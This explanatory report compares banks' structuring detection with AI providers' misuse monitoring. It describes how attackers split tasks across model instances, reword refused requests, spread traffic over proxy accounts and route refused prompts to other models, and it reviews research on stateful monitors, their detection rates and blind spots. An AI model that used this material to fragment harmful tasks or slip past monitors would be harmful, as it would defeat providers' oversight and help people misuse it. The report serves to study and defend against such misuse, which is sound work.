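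According to GAO, the US government imposed about $5.2 billion in penalties for breaches of anti-money-laundering rules between 2009 and 2015. Examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, though few of these violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall programme. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3 billion in penalties for that year, including one against TD Bank.

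The amount of over-reporting this causes is harder to measure, because someone would have to review a sample of SARs and decide which ones the bank had no good reason to file. The number of SARs rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, but more fraud could explain that increase as easily as more caution.

There is better evidence that institutions do more than the law requires. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a rule of thumb, that they file a new SAR at least every 90 days if suspicious activity continues. According to FinCEN and the federal banking regulators, people came to read this as a duty to conduct a separate review of the customer after every SAR. FinCEN had also encouraged institutions to document each decision not to file, but never required it. An officer who expects to have to justify not filing may find it just as easy to file a short report.

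### Unused reports

Banks, other businesses and individuals filed about 28.7 million reports under the Bank Secrecy Act in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's totals for each type. Three-quarters of them, 21.5 million, were CTRs. Most of the rest were SARs (4.8 million) and reports of foreign bank accounts (1.8 million).

One way to estimate how many reports matter is to count how often investigators contact the bank afterwards. Among Bank Policy Institute members that kept such records, a median of 4% of SARs and an average of 0.44% of CTRs led to a follow-up inquiry. If 4% held for all 640,000 SARs in the survey, investigators would have followed up on about 26,000, or roughly one for every 600 alerts.

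Follow-up inquiries undercount how often investigators use SARs, because an investigator who finds one in FinCEN's database can learn a suspect's address or account number from it without calling the bank. Investigators therefore used at least 4% of the SARs from those banks, and the other 96% include both useful and useless reports. An inquiry also doesn't prove that the customer did anything wrong.

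Another way is to count how many reports investigators open. GAO did this for the 167 million CTRs filed from fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's online portal by the end of that period. The share was only 7.6% even for reports from 2014, which had been available the longest.

Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems, which the portal's records do not cover. GAO therefore combined both sources for 2023, the last full year available. That year, agencies accessed between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the 167 million CTRs, or less than 3%.

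Access records can overstate or understate how many reports people read. A user of the portal can download 5,000 reports at once and look at none of them. The tax investigators' own system records an access whenever someone loads a page that includes information from a CTR. But a user can also see some of a report's contents in the portal's search results without leaving a record, or download it once and share it with several colleagues.

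The kinds of CTR that agencies accessed most also suggest that access counts are a poor guide to usefulness. In 2023, agencies accessed 2.3% of CTRs overall, but 52% of those that combined the transactions of more than 50 people or businesses. A report with many names will match many searches, and some officials told GAO that such reports are hard to interpret and produce false matches. The high access rate may therefore partly reflect wasted effort.

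Agencies accessed fewer than 2% of the CTRs that named food shops, restaurants or petrol stations, the three industries that appeared most often. These businesses handle a lot of cash for ordinary reasons. Department of Homeland Security officials suggested that agencies leave most CTRs unopened because the reports largely reflect lawful activity.

An unopened CTR is like an unused entry in a directory, because filing one doesn't imply that the customer did anything suspicious. An unused SAR may be worse for the customer, since it records that a bank found them suspicious.

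### What investigators use the reports for

Police and tax investigators usually search the database for someone they already suspect. They can't know in advance whose name they will need, so a low access rate does not show that the unused entries are worthless. The database's value depends on whether the entries they do look up justify the cost of compiling all of them.

CTRs are fairly cheap to compile, averaging about $7 each at the 11 banks GAO studied. If other institutions had similar costs, 21.5 million reports would cost around $150 million a year. SARs cost the same 11 banks from about $300 to $18,000 each.

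The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses both heavily. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), its criminal investigators checked 94% of their cases against the reports in fiscal year 2025. In 88.6% of the investigations they opened that year, the main suspect appeared in at least one report.

Far fewer investigations, 11.7% by the IRS's own figures, started with a report of any type. SARs accounted for 89.3% of these, so about 10.4% of investigations began with a SAR, and 1.1% began with a CTR. Guy Ficco, the IRS's head of criminal investigation, nevertheless said in a press release that the data are "often the first signal that something isn't right" (IRS, 2026).

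The 88.6% doesn't show how often the reports helped an investigation, only how often they were linked to a suspect. Many people who run cash businesses appear in CTRs, as do the employees they send to the bank. The 98% conviction rate that the IRS cites for cases involving these reports has the same problem, since such cases make up nearly nine-tenths of those that its investigators recommend for prosecution. To show that the reports helped, the IRS would need to compare these cases with similar ones in which the suspect appeared in no report.

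The FBI's figures are lower and vary by type of crime. FinCEN states that 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's organised crime and drugs programme had links to SARs or CTRs, compared with 15.1% of its active international terrorism investigations.

Investigators value the reports. GAO surveyed the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database, and 60% responded. It estimates that 91% of agencies consider CTRs important to investigations or prosecutions, and that 47% search them as standard practice in every case. In FinCEN's own survey, 90% of respondents said the data helped them identify new leads. But only about 1,400 users responded, and FinCEN acknowledges that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

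GAO estimates that 90% of the agencies that like CTRs could have used SARs instead, and that 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. IRS investigators started about 35 cases a year from CTRs between 2020 and 2022. Institutions filed 20.6 million CTRs in 2022, or roughly 600,000 for each case.

Another defence of the CTR is that it changes how criminals behave. Officials at many agencies told GAO that the $10,000 rule forces criminals into behaviour that is easier to detect, such as structuring, which banks then report in SARs. Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. From 2019 to 2022, law enforcement agencies used the portal to access SARs about structuring more than 450,000 times a year, though they may have opened some reports more than once.

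Follow-up and access rates also leave out deterrence. If someone decides not to launder money through a bank because of the reporting rules, there is no report to count. But the 900,000 instances can't be counted as successes, because they involve, in unknown proportions, people with lawful money who avoided CTRs and people who never meant to avoid them.

Banks also can't count the launderers who never trigger an alert, so nobody can calculate the system's recall. GAO found that few agencies other than the IRS track whether CTRs lead to charges or convictions, and in earlier work it found that some agencies struggled to define what it means to "use" a report. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that the government did not regularly tell banks whether their reports were useful, although bank representatives wanted to know.

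### Structurers with lawful money

When a customer splits honest money to avoid CTRs, the bank's alert is correct, but it is a false lead for an investigator looking for drug dealers or tax evaders.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. TIGTA examined cases in which IRS investigators had seized money through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property linked to a crime without convicting the owner.

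TIGTA randomly selected 306 of 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for seizing assets. It dropped five that did not belong in the audit. In another 23, the documents were sealed, secret or too incomplete to show where the money came from.

| Result | Investigations | Share of the 278 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal source of money or other illegal activity | 26 | 9% |
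| Lawful source, but tax violations | 21 | 8% |
| Lawful source and no evidence of any other offence | 231 | 83% |
| Total with enough information | 278 | 100% |

The last two groups together make up 252 of the 278 investigations, and in these TIGTA found no evidence that the money came from crime. Businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations accounted for 210 of the 252. In the 231 cases without any other offence, the government kept $17.1 million.

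These results do not mean that nine in ten structurers have lawful money. TIGTA looked only at seizures, a tiny fraction of the cases banks report, and only at those where structuring was the main ground. If investigators could prove that someone was laundering drug money, they could use that as the main ground instead, and the case would not be in the sample.

Some prosecutors also promoted "quick hit" seizures, in which investigators took the money soon after spotting the pattern and then negotiated a settlement. This saved effort but left less time to discover other crimes. The IRS generally did not send these cases to its own auditors, so some tax evasion may have gone unnoticed. TIGTA thought the transaction patterns in many cases might indicate tax avoidance.

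Even so, the audit shows what can go wrong when investigators act on a pattern of deposits. The IRS programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, but by TIGTA's count it mostly took money from people with no other known offence. Police also had a financial incentive, because state and local agencies that took part in an investigation could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. Other agencies received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases in fiscal years 2012 to 2015.

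The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The *New York Times* reported on the seizures the same month, and the Department of Justice adopted a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. In 2016, the IRS wrote to people who had lost money since fiscal year 2009 and invited them to ask for it back.

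Congress then wrote the restriction into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Structuring legally earned money is still an offence, but the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime.

### Customers who were not structuring

Some deposits look like structuring but aren't. A shop that takes in $9,000 a week will deposit about that much each week, even if its owner has never heard of a CTR. To prove structuring, the government must show that the customer knew about the bank's duty to report and intended to evade it.

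A customer can be guilty of avoiding a report without knowing that doing so is illegal. The Supreme Court ruled in Waldemar Ratzlaf's case in 1994 that the government had to prove such knowledge, but Congress responded by changing the law. A customer who keeps her deposits small to save the cashier paperwork could therefore be guilty, while a customer with an identical bank statement who doesn't know about the reporting rule is innocent.

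No study has counted how many alerts or SARs concern people like the second owner, though TIGTA's audit gives a rough indication. In 54 of the investigations, the owners gave a realistic defence or explanation for their transactions, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered it. Some of these explanations may have been untrue, but the IRS could not have known how many of the owners were innocent if it didn't check.

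Such mistakes were more likely because investigators usually seized the money before interviewing its owners. They relied mainly on the pattern of transactions to get a seizure warrant, which requires probable cause. They generally held the interviews on the day of the seizure, before the owners knew that their money was gone, and then used the answers as evidence of what the owners had known and intended. Investigators told the owner about rights such as the right to remain silent in only five of 229 interviews.

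The courts corrected few of these mistakes, because only one owner in the 252 lawful-money cases took her case to a judgment. She won because the government had missed a 90-day deadline, so the ruling did not settle whether she had been structuring. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a deal over the money. An innocent owner might accept such an offer rather than risk a trial.

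### The 2025 guidance and proposals for change

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and four federal financial regulators issued guidance confirming that banks are not required to file the weakest kind of structuring report, a SAR based only on transactions being near $10,000. The guidance also confirmed that banks need not conduct a separate review after each SAR or document their reasons for not filing one.

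FinCEN said it did not want institutions to spend resources on work that gives investigators no critical information. But the guidance did not change the law, and a bank that dismisses a real case still risks a penalty. FinCEN's latest annual figures cover fiscal year 2025, which ended nine days before the agencies published the guidance, so they cannot show whether banks now file fewer SARs.

Higher thresholds would reduce the number of reports more directly. According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, banks would have filed 65% fewer CTRs and 21% fewer SARs in 2018 if the $10,000 threshold for CTRs and the $5,000 threshold for banks' SARs had both been twice as high. In September 2026, the Treasury was considering raising both thresholds, partly to reduce the burden on small community banks, according to PYMNTS. If the new thresholds also depend on how long a bank has known a customer,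 they could help an established bakery more than a new one.

IRS investigators defend the current CTR limit. According to the IRS, the main suspect in nearly half of the investigations they opened in fiscal year 2025 had a CTR for less than $20,000. Raising the limit to $20,000 would have eliminated those reports, but not necessarily the investigations, since few of the investigations began with a CTR.

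The $1,000 order for Texas and New Mexico that Blankenship describes lowers the reporting threshold instead, but only for certain money services businesses. Investigators do open CTRs from such businesses more often than those from banks. In 2023 they accessed nearly 10% of the CTRs that money services businesses nationwide had filed in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, compared with less than 3% of those filed by banks.

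## What do AI providers monitor, and what have they caught?

Much of the evidence on banks' monitoring comes from outside auditors such as GAO and TIGTA, while the evidence on AI providers' monitoring comes mostly from their own reports about operations they have stopped. These reports show that providers look at whole accounts and groups of accounts, and that they have caught operations whose individual requests looked harmless, though many of those operations were very large.

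### Signals and sanctions

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has described its account monitoring mainly in connection with distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but competitors can also use distillation to copy a model without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs have used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fake accounts.

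Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, mention these sources of evidence:

- Classifiers flag requests about dangerous biology or cyberattacks, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.
- Other software looks for unusual patterns of use, such as many accounts that send similar requests.
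- Accounts may share a payment method, an internet address or other technical details.
- Other AI companies and outside researchers sometimes pass on what they have seen.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates suspected misuse. The company can block a request, require the user to prove their identity, or ban the account. After some bans, it also watches for new accounts opened by the same people. Since autumn 2026, it has set tighter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning.

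OpenAI also acts against groups of accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ban on a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing. The report also covers a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that came back after OpenAI disrupted it. OpenAI must have kept some record of the operation to recognise it when it returned.

Providers are less open about their thresholds. Anthropic names the signals it uses but does not say how many blocked requests lead to a ban, over what period it counts them, or how it weighs a suspicious payment card against an innocent-looking conversation. Like banks, providers have good reason to keep these numbers confidential, but outsiders then cannot check whether the rules work.

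### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers who had split their attacks into tasks that looked harmless. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

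The hackers' software split each attack into technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The software kept track of the overall attack and combined the results from many sessions, so the plan was mostly hidden from Anthropic. The hackers also falsely claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic credits the eventual detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", but does not say whether a monitor had combined evidence from several sessions. A stateless monitor could also have caught the hackers, because each new request was another chance to flag something suspicious. However, only a stateful monitor could detect a campaign in which every request looked acceptable on its own. The case shows that fragmentation can fail when an attacker sends enough requests, but it doesn't show that Anthropic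 could link the separate requests.

Speed was another possible clue. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type. A provider could set a limit on requests per hour, much as a bank adds up cash transactions over a rolling window, but many honest companies run software that uses Claude at that speed.

After the first detection, investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. In November 2025 it was still prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

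### Copying Claude

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts generated over 16 million exchanges (a request and Claude's answer), or roughly 700 per account.

A typical request asked for expert data analysis with the reasoning written out, which any business might want. It looked suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Anthropic could see this pattern without knowing who owned the accounts. The repetition also shows which accounts are responsible, which the bunching test for banks does not.

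Payment data and timing played a small part. Anthropic mentions them only for DeepSeek, whose accounts shared payment methods and synchronised their requests, apparently to spread the load. DeepSeek was responsible for about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total.

Anthropic traced 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot through request metadata (technical information sent with a request), which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot had used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic traced the remaining 13 million exchanges to MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, and confirmed that the timing fitted the company's published product plans. This evidence shows who was behind the accounts, but it may not be what first drew attention to them.

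In September, Anthropic reported further copying by seven Chinese labs, including the same three. The largest campaign, by Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, more than nine times the February total. The table shows the average traffic per account for some of the campaigns.

| Company | Period | Exchanges or requests | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account per day |
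|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Moonshot's accounts would have been hard to spot one at a time, because six requests a day is light use and the requests weren't repetitive. Moonshot had forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi, so the requests came from real people with all sorts of purposes. A bank would have the same difficulty spotting a launderer who pays thousands of smurfs to make one small deposit each.

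To detect such networks, Anthropic looks for technical signs that an account belongs to a proxy service. It then tries to identify the organisation using the service so it can act against all the accounts together. This doesn't always stop the organisation. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A running total for each account is less useful when one account's history can mix the work of several organisations. A provider that combines activity across accounts therefore also has to separate the users who share an account.

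Another lab tried reformulation on a large scale, sending more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the lab used those techniques in a larger campaign. Thousands of failed attempts should be a strong warning sign if the monitor counts them together and acts before the user finds a version that works.

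### The October 2026 defences

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that new defences had reduced the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers copy by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as measuring the reduction in "reasoning tokens", the small pieces of text that make up the working Claude writes out before it answers.

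Copiers want a model's reasoning because it makes better training material than the answers alone. The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on a test in which Anthropic trained models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained only on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

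Much of the new system restricts what users can obtain, whether or not anyone suspects them. Business accounts created after August 31, 2026 that use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5 through the API, the interface for connecting software to the model, can't edit the earlier part of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. Such edits had been a common way to make the model reveal its reasoning. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.

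A two-stage classifier screens for extraction attempts. Its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to 许. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began.

The announced reduction is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how well the classifier or the bans work on their own. The restrictions could have sharply reduced how much distillers collected even if none of them were identified. Similarly, a bank that stopped accepting cash would see much less structuring without improving its monitoring. Someone who asks a model dangerous questions usually wants the answer rather than the reasoning, so hiding the reasoning would do little to stop them.

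The false-positive rate also doesn't measure recall, since a classifier that never flagged anyone would have a false-positive rate of zero. Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises, so if some distillers switched to a method that its systems don't detect, the true reduction would be smaller than 90%.

Anthropic has also made failed attempts more expensive. Since September 24, 2026, it has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Ratzlaf could test a bank's limit for free, but a distiller who tries thousands of versions of a request now pays for each one. Honest customers also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

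These defences cost Anthropic money. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and acknowledges that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing. An AI provider keeps a paying customer if it overlooks a distiller, whereas a bank risks a fine for overlooking a launderer.

### Misuse that looks like ordinary work

Copying requires many requests, but other kinds of misuse may not. The September report includes cases where a single account's requests looked like office work or routine science.

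In one case, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The manager asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic calls such cases particularly difficult because each request seems "individually mundane". But the manager also used Claude to write briefings for a director, which openly described the work as a way around European trade controls and made the purpose of the other requests obvious. A stateful monitor would have had all the evidence it needed in one history, but it would have missed the briefings if a more careful user had written them elsewhere.

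In May 2026, a blocked request led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and other models. Anthropic's biology classifier had stopped someone who wanted help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because it was concerned that the research would take place at a military institute. The platform's developer had built a way to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them.

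The classifier had worked as intended, but only the human investigation revealed the platform. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days. Some of the platform's users also reached Claude through services that don't retain conversations, so Anthropic had less to examine.

In another case, the classifier did not stop a user from having Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The research was meant to weaken a virus, but the results could also help someone make one more harmful.

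The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Its operator had logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The network data were therefore more suspicious than the application itself, which would have given little reason to investigate if the same user had written it from a normal account.

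Anthropic also described two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work. It banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. Applying a rule about location is much easier than judging a user's purpose, so the bans resemble prosecuting someone for structuring when the source of the cash is unclear.

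Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

AI providers learn of some operations from outsiders. Lengo Songo, a French-language radio station in the Central African Republic, broadcast Russian propaganda that a user had prepared with Claude. Anthropic first learned of the operation from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries. Much of the material looked like a local journalist's work, so monitoring the requests alone could easily have missed it.

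OpenAI has encountered users who divide their work between companies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says people may use different models at different stages of an operation, along with websites and social media accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) sets out OpenAI's February 2026 cases in full, including romance scams and covert propaganda campaigns. In both, the harm depends on what happens after the text leaves ChatGPT. A provider that sees only a translation or a few friendly messages may have no reason to object, just as a bank can't add up deposits made at other banks.

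Google has reported that malicious software called PROMPTSTEAL used an AI model to generate commands while it ran. The commands were for collecting information about a computer and copying documents from it. System administrators need similar commands. The software sent its requests to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models from many developers, so Google could not have caught them by monitoring accounts for its own model, Gemini. Google's researchers discovered them by studying the malware.

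### The cases providers miss

Providers can publish only the cases they know about. Security researchers at Cisco Talos studied criminals' own prompt logs, which suggest that splitting a task often wasn't stopped (Mascellino, 2026, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*). Hackers had accidentally left these logs exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so they are also a biased sample, drawn only from people who were careless at least once. The logs prove that safeguards miss some split tasks, but they aren't enough to estimate what share.

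Published cases also make misuse look larger and more elaborate than it probably is. If ten large operations and 1,000 small ones misuse a model in a year, and the provider catches nine large ones and ten small ones, large operations make up almost half of the 19 known cases but only about 1% of the total. The provider may also choose the most interesting of the 19 to write about. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September report are notable and novel rather than typical.

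TIGTA's audit of seizures was also selective, but its auditors could sample at random from a known list of investigations. No such list exists for people who have evaded an AI provider's safeguards.

Size matters so much because weak evidence adds up. For example, a classifier might flag 1% of a distiller's requests and 0.1% of everyone else's, and a rule might alert an investigator when an account collects four flags. The table applies this rule to three invented users, assuming each request is flagged independently.

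| User | Requests | Expected flags | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distiller | 700 | 7 | 92% |
| Innocent heavy user | 700 | 0.7 | 0.6% |
| Person with ten dangerous questions, each flagged 1% of the time | 10 | 0.1 | About 0.0002% |

The classifier misses 99 out of 100 of the distiller's requests, but the rule still catches most distillers who send as many requests as the average account in the February campaigns. It almost never catches the person who asks ten questions. Even if the classifier were much better and flagged 20% of dangerous questions, that person would have only about a 12% chance of triggering an alert.

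Copiers can't easily avoid this by asking less, because a few hundred answers are little use for training a model that competes with Claude. They can spread their requests over more accounts, but buying, registering and maintaining those accounts creates other evidence. Launderers face a similar constraint. Someone with $1 million in cash needs at least 112 deposits to keep each one at $9,000 or less. But a person who wants to learn one dangerous thing may need only a handful of answers.

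A provider can investigate after a single flag when the subject is dangerous enough, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case. This helps only if at least one request looks dangerous by itself, so someone who has divided a task well may never trigger a flag.

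## Can a monitor recognise a harmful request that has been split or reworded?

Monitors can recognise many split or reworded requests if they compare each request with earlier ones. In tests, the best monitors have caught between two-thirds and nine-tenths of attacks while wrongly flagging at most a few percent of innocent traffic. However, much of the traffic in these tests was artificial, and most researchers tested their monitor only on data they had assembled themselves.

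### Bank methods and their counterparts

Each of the main bank methods for detecting structuring has a possible counterpart for AI requests.

| Bank method | Possible counterpart | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of a transaction | Score for how suspicious one request looks | Tested; often misses split requests |
| Rolling sum of deposits | Scores accumulated over a conversation or an account | Tested on collected conversations and invented users |
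| Network of payments | Clusters of similar requests from many accounts | Tested in simulated traffic |
| Bunching below a threshold | Too many scores just below a classifier's cutoff | Related ideas proposed, but not tested |

Since suspicion scores have no common unit, a running total of them is only a rule of thumb.

The counterpart of Jensen and colleagues' bunching test would look for an unusual number of scores just below the cutoff τ. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a user rewords a refused request until it passes, with scores of 0.8, 0.65, 0.55 and finally 0.48. If many users do the same, accepted requests will pile up just below 0.5.

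Looking for requests close to the threshold would work less well against splitting. Launderers stay near the threshold to save effort, but an AI user can easily make every part of a task look ordinary. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues plotted how the model Llama 3 represents requests internally. Reworded versions of refused questions lay close to the originals. The parts of split questions mostly lay among questions that models readily answer, and splitting a question into more parts made them look even more ordinary.

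None of the monitors below uses a bunching test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose two related warning signs but test neither. One is repeated near-copies of requests the model has already refused, and the other is usage that keeps approaching a quota without exceeding it.

### Comparing new requests with refused ones

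To catch a reworded request, a monitor has to compare meanings rather than words. It can do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and software produces it in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If e(x) is the embedding of a new request x, scaled to length 1, and R is the set of recently refused requests, the monitor can calculate

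m(x) = the largest value of e(x) · e(r) for any r in R

The dot product is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The monitor raises an alert if m(x) is above a chosen cutoff.

For example, suppose a school's tutoring assistant refuses to write a pupil's essay on ambition in *Macbeth*. If the pupil then asks for a "model answer" on the same subject, m(x) might be 0.9, while a question about photosynthesis might get 0.1. But m(x) could also be high if the pupil accepts the refusal and asks how to plan the essay, so similarity alone doesn't prove evasion.

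*Rapid Response* (2024) describes a similar method that uses a shared library of known jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards. For each new request, the software finds the five most similar jailbreaks in the library and gives them to a classifier as examples. Another version trains a simple statistical classifier on the embeddings and gives each ordinary request five times the weight of a jailbreak. Like a bank's list of typologies, the library can help catch a user on the first attempt if someone else has tried something similar.

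The best evidence for comparing requests comes from two monitors designed mainly to detect split requests. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tested theirs against automated software that splits a task and tries new parts when earlier ones fail. The software achieved its goal about 99% of the time without the monitor and 9% with it. The researchers had expected a higher success rate than this, based on their other tests, and they attribute the difference to the failed attempts, which stayed in the monitor's database and made later attempts easier to match. When another model reworded every part, the success rate rose only to about 16%.

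In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), people attacked a monitor that compares requests across accounts. The attackers reused variants of the same jailbreaks, even after switching accounts. The monitor flagged them more often when it had stored more related activity from other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens.

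Neither experiment separately tests the simple rule of comparing a new request with the same user's recently refused requests. But they suggest that failed attempts are valuable evidence and that a provider should keep some record of them.

### Reading a whole conversation

When someone splits a task within one conversation, the monitor has all the parts and only needs to assess them together. DecomposedHarm is a dataset that tests whether a monitor can do this. It contains 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. The tasks include questions, image generation and jobs for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools.

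*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, which introduced the dataset in 2025, reports that the split tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. Its researchers then added a sequential monitor, a small language model that judges the conversation so far at each new request. With carefully written instructions, the monitor stopped 93% of the attacks. It did better than Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delays by 50%.

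The 93% includes every case in which the monitor raised a flag at or before the step that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flagged every conversation at the first message would score 100%, so the figure means little without a false-positive rate.

An attacker can also mix unrelated requests into the conversation. The researchers tested this with large numbers of random tasks, together with automated attacks on the monitor, and report that it remained robust. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the same work as showing that unrelated requests make harm harder to recognise. Both descriptions can be true if the monitor lost some accuracy but still caught most attacks. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at least still has the early steps in view, however many unrelated requests follow them.

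Rereading becomes expensive as the history grows. If a conversation has N messages of ℓ tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads Nℓ tokens in total. One that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads

ℓ + 2ℓ + … + Nℓ = ℓN(N + 1)/2

If a monitor rereads all earlier messages each time a new one arrives, it processes 5,500 tokens instead of 1,000 for ten messages of 100 tokens each, and about 50 million instead of 100,000 for 1,000 such messages. A provider could therefore reread a short conversation this way, but probably not a year of someone's requests.

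Accumulating scores takes much less computation, but a weighted average can never exceed its highest score. Ten requests that each score 0.4 still average 0.4, however suspicious they are together. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) shows that this makes averages unsuitable for detecting attacks spread over several messages. It instead adds up three signals: the highest score, how persistently the conversation looks risky, and how many kinds of risk appear in it. The method uses a library of text patterns and doesn't need a language model.

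In a test on 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations, this formula caught 90.8% of the attacks (about 534) and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the benign conversations (about 121). These are good results for such a simple method, but the attacks and the benign conversations came from different collections, so the formula may have picked up differences between the collections that have nothing to do with harm.

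Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, found such an artefact in their own work. They generated 7,525 attacks of up to eight turns each and used embeddings to trace how each conversation moved between subjects. A classifier could use the shape of this path to tell successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.1%. But successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit, so the classifier was mostly measuring length. When they compared only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 65% and 70%. Some signal remained even after two turns. Since every conversation in the study was an attack, the results don't show whether the method could tell attacks from ordinary use.

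### Remembering the most suspicious requests

A monitor that follows an account for months can't reread everything, so it has to choose what to keep. In 2025, Brown and colleagues created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), a method for generating questions to test such monitors. They wanted questions that are too hard for a weak model without safeguards and that a strong model with safeguards refuses. An attacker would then have a reason to split the question and send the parts to the strong model.

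The researchers began with 4,800 candidate questions, which GPT-4.1 had produced by rewriting existing questions about hazardous knowledge. They kept the 4,042 for which several strong models without strict safeguards agreed on the answer, and then the 1,227 of those that Claude models refused. Removing the questions that weak models could answer left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity.

GPT-5 almost never answered these biology questions when asked directly. The best jailbreak got the right answer 18.7% of the time, and an improved splitting method got it 50.6% of the time.

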